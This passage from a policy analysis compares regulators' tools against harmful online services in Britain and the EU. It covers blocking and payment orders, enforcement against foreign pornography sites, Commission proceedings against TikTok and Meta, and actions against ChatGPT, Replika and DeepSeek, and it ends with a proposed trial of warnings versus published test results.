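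Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, prefers to judge the regulator by how companies behave. In the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), he cites X as a company that has changed, and says that even Meta is engaging with Ofcom while suing it. However, at a hearing recorded in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began. Nine months is a short time for a law of this scope, but children's exposure is closer to what Parliament wanted to change than the number of fines or new settings.

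### Blocking services and cutting off their money

When a fine fails, Ofcom can ask a court for what it calls business disruption measures. One kind of order requires companies such as payment firms and advertising networks to stop serving a site. Another requires internet providers or app stores to restrict access to it. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the ICO has no such power.

Ofcom finds these powers too narrow. It can apply only while a service is breaking its duties, so a site that blocks British users during the proceedings is safe from an order even if it could reopen the next day. Nor can Ofcom get an order merely because a company has not paid. In the letter, Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider:

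- orders against services that have stopped a breach but could easily resume it;
- blocking or payment orders for an unpaid fine alone;
- an easier test for interim orders in urgent cases;
- "dynamic" orders that Ofcom could extend to copies of a site without going back to court;
- a power for Ofcom itself to require urgent action from a provider.

The proposal on unpaid fines would give foreign companies a reason to pay if they want British customers. But a court could also block a lawful and now harmless service for all its users because of an old debt. The last proposal would be most useful if a chatbot began to encourage self-harm after an update, because a court case might outlast the faulty version. It also needs the strictest limits, since no judge would review the order first.

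### Germany and the pornography sites in Cyprus

For years the largest pornography sites ignored the German rule that only adults in closed user groups may access pornography. In 2020 the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW prohibited several of them, including Pornhub and YouPorn, from operating in Germany without proper age checks. Their operators were based in Cyprus, so they invoked the country-of-origin rule.

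The EU's E-Commerce Directive, which contains the rule, allows exceptions. A member state can act against a service based elsewhere in the EU if the service seriously endangers an interest such as the protection of minors and the measure is proportionate. Normally the state must first ask the home country to act, then notify that country and the European Commission if the response is inadequate. In urgent cases it can act first and explain afterwards.

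The Düsseldorf Administrative Court sided with the authority in summary proceedings in 2021, and a higher court agreed in 2022, both accepting that the danger to children justified an exception. The sites still did not check ages, so the authorities turned to internet providers. In March 2022 the KJM decided that the largest providers should block xHamster, another site based in Cyprus. The block stopped working when xHamster moved its German pages to a slightly different web address. The authorities had to start again for each new address, which the site could register in minutes.

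In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it legally harder for Germany to enforce its age-check duty against companies in other member states. In a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought over an Austrian law, the court held that a member state may not impose general rules on a whole category of services based elsewhere in the EU. The exception covers measures against a particular service. Germany's duty applies to every pornography site, so a company in Cyprus can argue that the duty does not bind it. The German authorities can answer that each order targets a single service, but they still need grounds beyond a breach of the general German rule.

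Under the reformed JMStV, once the authorities have acted against a site, they can have copies with essentially the same content blocked without repeating the whole procedure. They can also forbid banks and payment services from processing payments to the site. The payment ban may have little effect on a pornography site funded by advertising, but it could hurt one that sells subscriptions. Both powers are still subject to the limits of EU law, and a user with a VPN can usually get around a German block.

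A company can also choose to leave a market. In June 2025 Aylo, the owner of Pornhub and YouPorn, closed its sites to French visitors in protest at France's age-check law. The closure may have protected French children from those sites, but it also led adults, and presumably some teenagers, to look for others that ignored the law.

### The Commission takes over the largest platforms

The DSA avoids much of the country-of-origin problem by letting the European Commission supervise the largest platforms itself. In May 2025 the Commission opened proceedings against Pornhub, XNXX, XVideos and Stripchat, which let in anyone who clicked a button to confirm they were an adult. In 2026 it preliminarily found that these sites had failed to protect minors.

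It also issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta. The TikTok findings, issued in February 2026, concerned features that can encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised feed. The Meta findings concerned children under 13, who could join Instagram and Facebook by entering a false date of birth. The TikTok findings are more relevant to AI companions because the alleged harm comes from the app's design rather than any particular video.

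A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that a company can still contest. The company may inspect the Commission's file, reply in writing and offer binding commitments to change its service. If the Commission is not satisfied, it can adopt a final decision and impose a fine, which the company can challenge in court. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took almost two years to reach a preliminary finding. The 90-day limit on investigations proposed in the EU KIDS Act would be a drastic change, and perhaps unrealistic for a dispute about addictive design.

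The first fine under the DSA was the €120 million penalty on X in December 2025. It concerned X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and had nothing to do with minors. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* mentions the fine alongside Ofcom's £1 million penalty on AVS, a pornography company.

The Commission has moved much faster when it could threaten to stop a new feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment beforehand, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. Giving up a new feature in two markets is much easier for the company than rebuilding the feed its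 business depends on.

### What these powers can do about AI

The largest AI developers resemble TikTok and Reddit more than 4chan. They have offices and paying customers in Europe, so Ofcom's failure to collect from small foreign sites is weak evidence about how OpenAI or Google would respond to a fine. It is better evidence about small companion apps, which a few people can run from anywhere on another company's model.

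A chatbot that runs on a company's own servers is fairly easy to block, because an authority can target its web address, its app store listings and its income. Companion apps often depend on subscriptions, so orders to block payments may work better against them than against free pornography sites. Many also rent their model from a larger developer. If a British court ordered that developer to cut off a dangerous app, the app would stop working under every name and address until its owner found another model. Such an order seems possible because the legal definition of the services it can cover is broad, but no known case has tested this.

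At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age check. OpenAI closed the service in Italy and reopened it four weeks later with more information about its use of data, a way to object to that use, and a question about the user's age. The authority got a quick response, but the age question was the kind of self-declaration that the ICO now criticises.

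The same authority acted against the companion app Replika in February 2023, citing risks to children. In 2025 it fined the app's developer €5 million and said that the age checks added since then were still deficient. Quick changes to a product are therefore weak evidence that a sanction worked unless somebody tests them.

Blocking is less effective against models that people can download. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, which anyone could still download from another website, and smaller versions ran on an ordinary computer. An order to an internet provider cannot remove a copy from a user's hard drive or add a safeguard to it. For such models, authorities would have to act before the developer publishes the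 weights, or pursue the companies that build services on them.

A company's withdrawal from a market also protects people less when its product endangers people other than its users. If a companion app leaves Britain, most British children lose access to it, but if the developer of a hacking agent leaves, someone in another country can still use the agent to break into a British hospital's computers. Sanctions against this kind of risk need the cooperation of the country where the developer is based, usually the United States.

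American regulators have also ordered the deletion of algorithms, a sanction that suits AI well. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company formerly called Weight Watchers of collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without their parents' consent. Under the settlement the company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms it had built with them. For a developer that has spent years on a model, an order to delete it could cost far more than a fine. Such an order would be out of proportion for most breaches, and it would not remove copies that others have downloaded.

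### Do warnings work faster than fines?

Many of the quickest changes came without a fine. Snap revised its risk assessment for My AI within seven weeks of the ICO's preliminary notice, OpenAI changed ChatGPT in four weeks to return to Italy, and TikTok suspended its rewards in two days. Fines came years after the breach, and by then the company had usually changed the service or left. On this evidence, a regulator with a small staff should spend most of its time on early warnings and published test results, and less on penalty cases that lawyers can prolong.

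Defenders of fines reply that companies heed a warning because they fear the sanctions that could follow. Snap faced a possible order to withdraw My AI, OpenAI had already lost the Italian market, and TikTok knew that the Commission could suspend its rewards. These cases show the value of being able to stop a product more than that of criticism alone. Publicity also works best on companies with a reputation to protect. xAI apparently made no correction after jugendschutz.net published its test of Grok's extremist answers, and three of the sites that Ofcom fined did not change.

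A fine may also mainly affect companies other than the one fined. In March 2026, shortly after fining Reddit £14.47 million for weak age checks, the ICO wrote to large platforms, telling them to stop relying on self-declared ages and asking several of them to show how their checks met its expectations. The fine probably made platforms take the letter more seriously. But no count of what the Reddit case achieved includes changes at other platforms, and the timing alone does not show whether the fine or the letter caused them.

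Warnings seem to work faster, but sanctions seem to work better on companies that do not want to cooperate. A sensible regulator would first issue a warning, publish the test and set a date to repeat it. It would then use a stop order if the fault were dangerous, and a fine if the company had profited from delay. How much each step adds is unknown, because regulators have not measured the same fault before and after each one.

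Authorities could use test accounts to measure whether publishing test results changes products more than a private warning does. An authority might identify 84 companion apps that fail the same test, for example by continuing a sexual conversation with a user who says they are 13. It would send a private warning to half of them, chosen at random, and publish the results for the other half. Testers who did not know which apps were in which group would repeat the test after one, three and six months. If 30% of the apps fixed the fault after a private warning and 60% after publication, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would have to exclude apps with the most dangerous faults, because the authority should act against those at once.

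An authority that cannot investigate every app at once could draw lots to decide which cases to open first, then compare the apps under investigation with those still waiting. Only the order of investigations would be random, because fining companies at random would be unfair. The testers should also use accounts in countries without the rule, to see whether a company fixed its product everywhere or only where the rule applies. They should count apps that leave the market separately from apps that become safer, since otherwise a withdrawal like Imgur's could be mistaken for a safety improvement.
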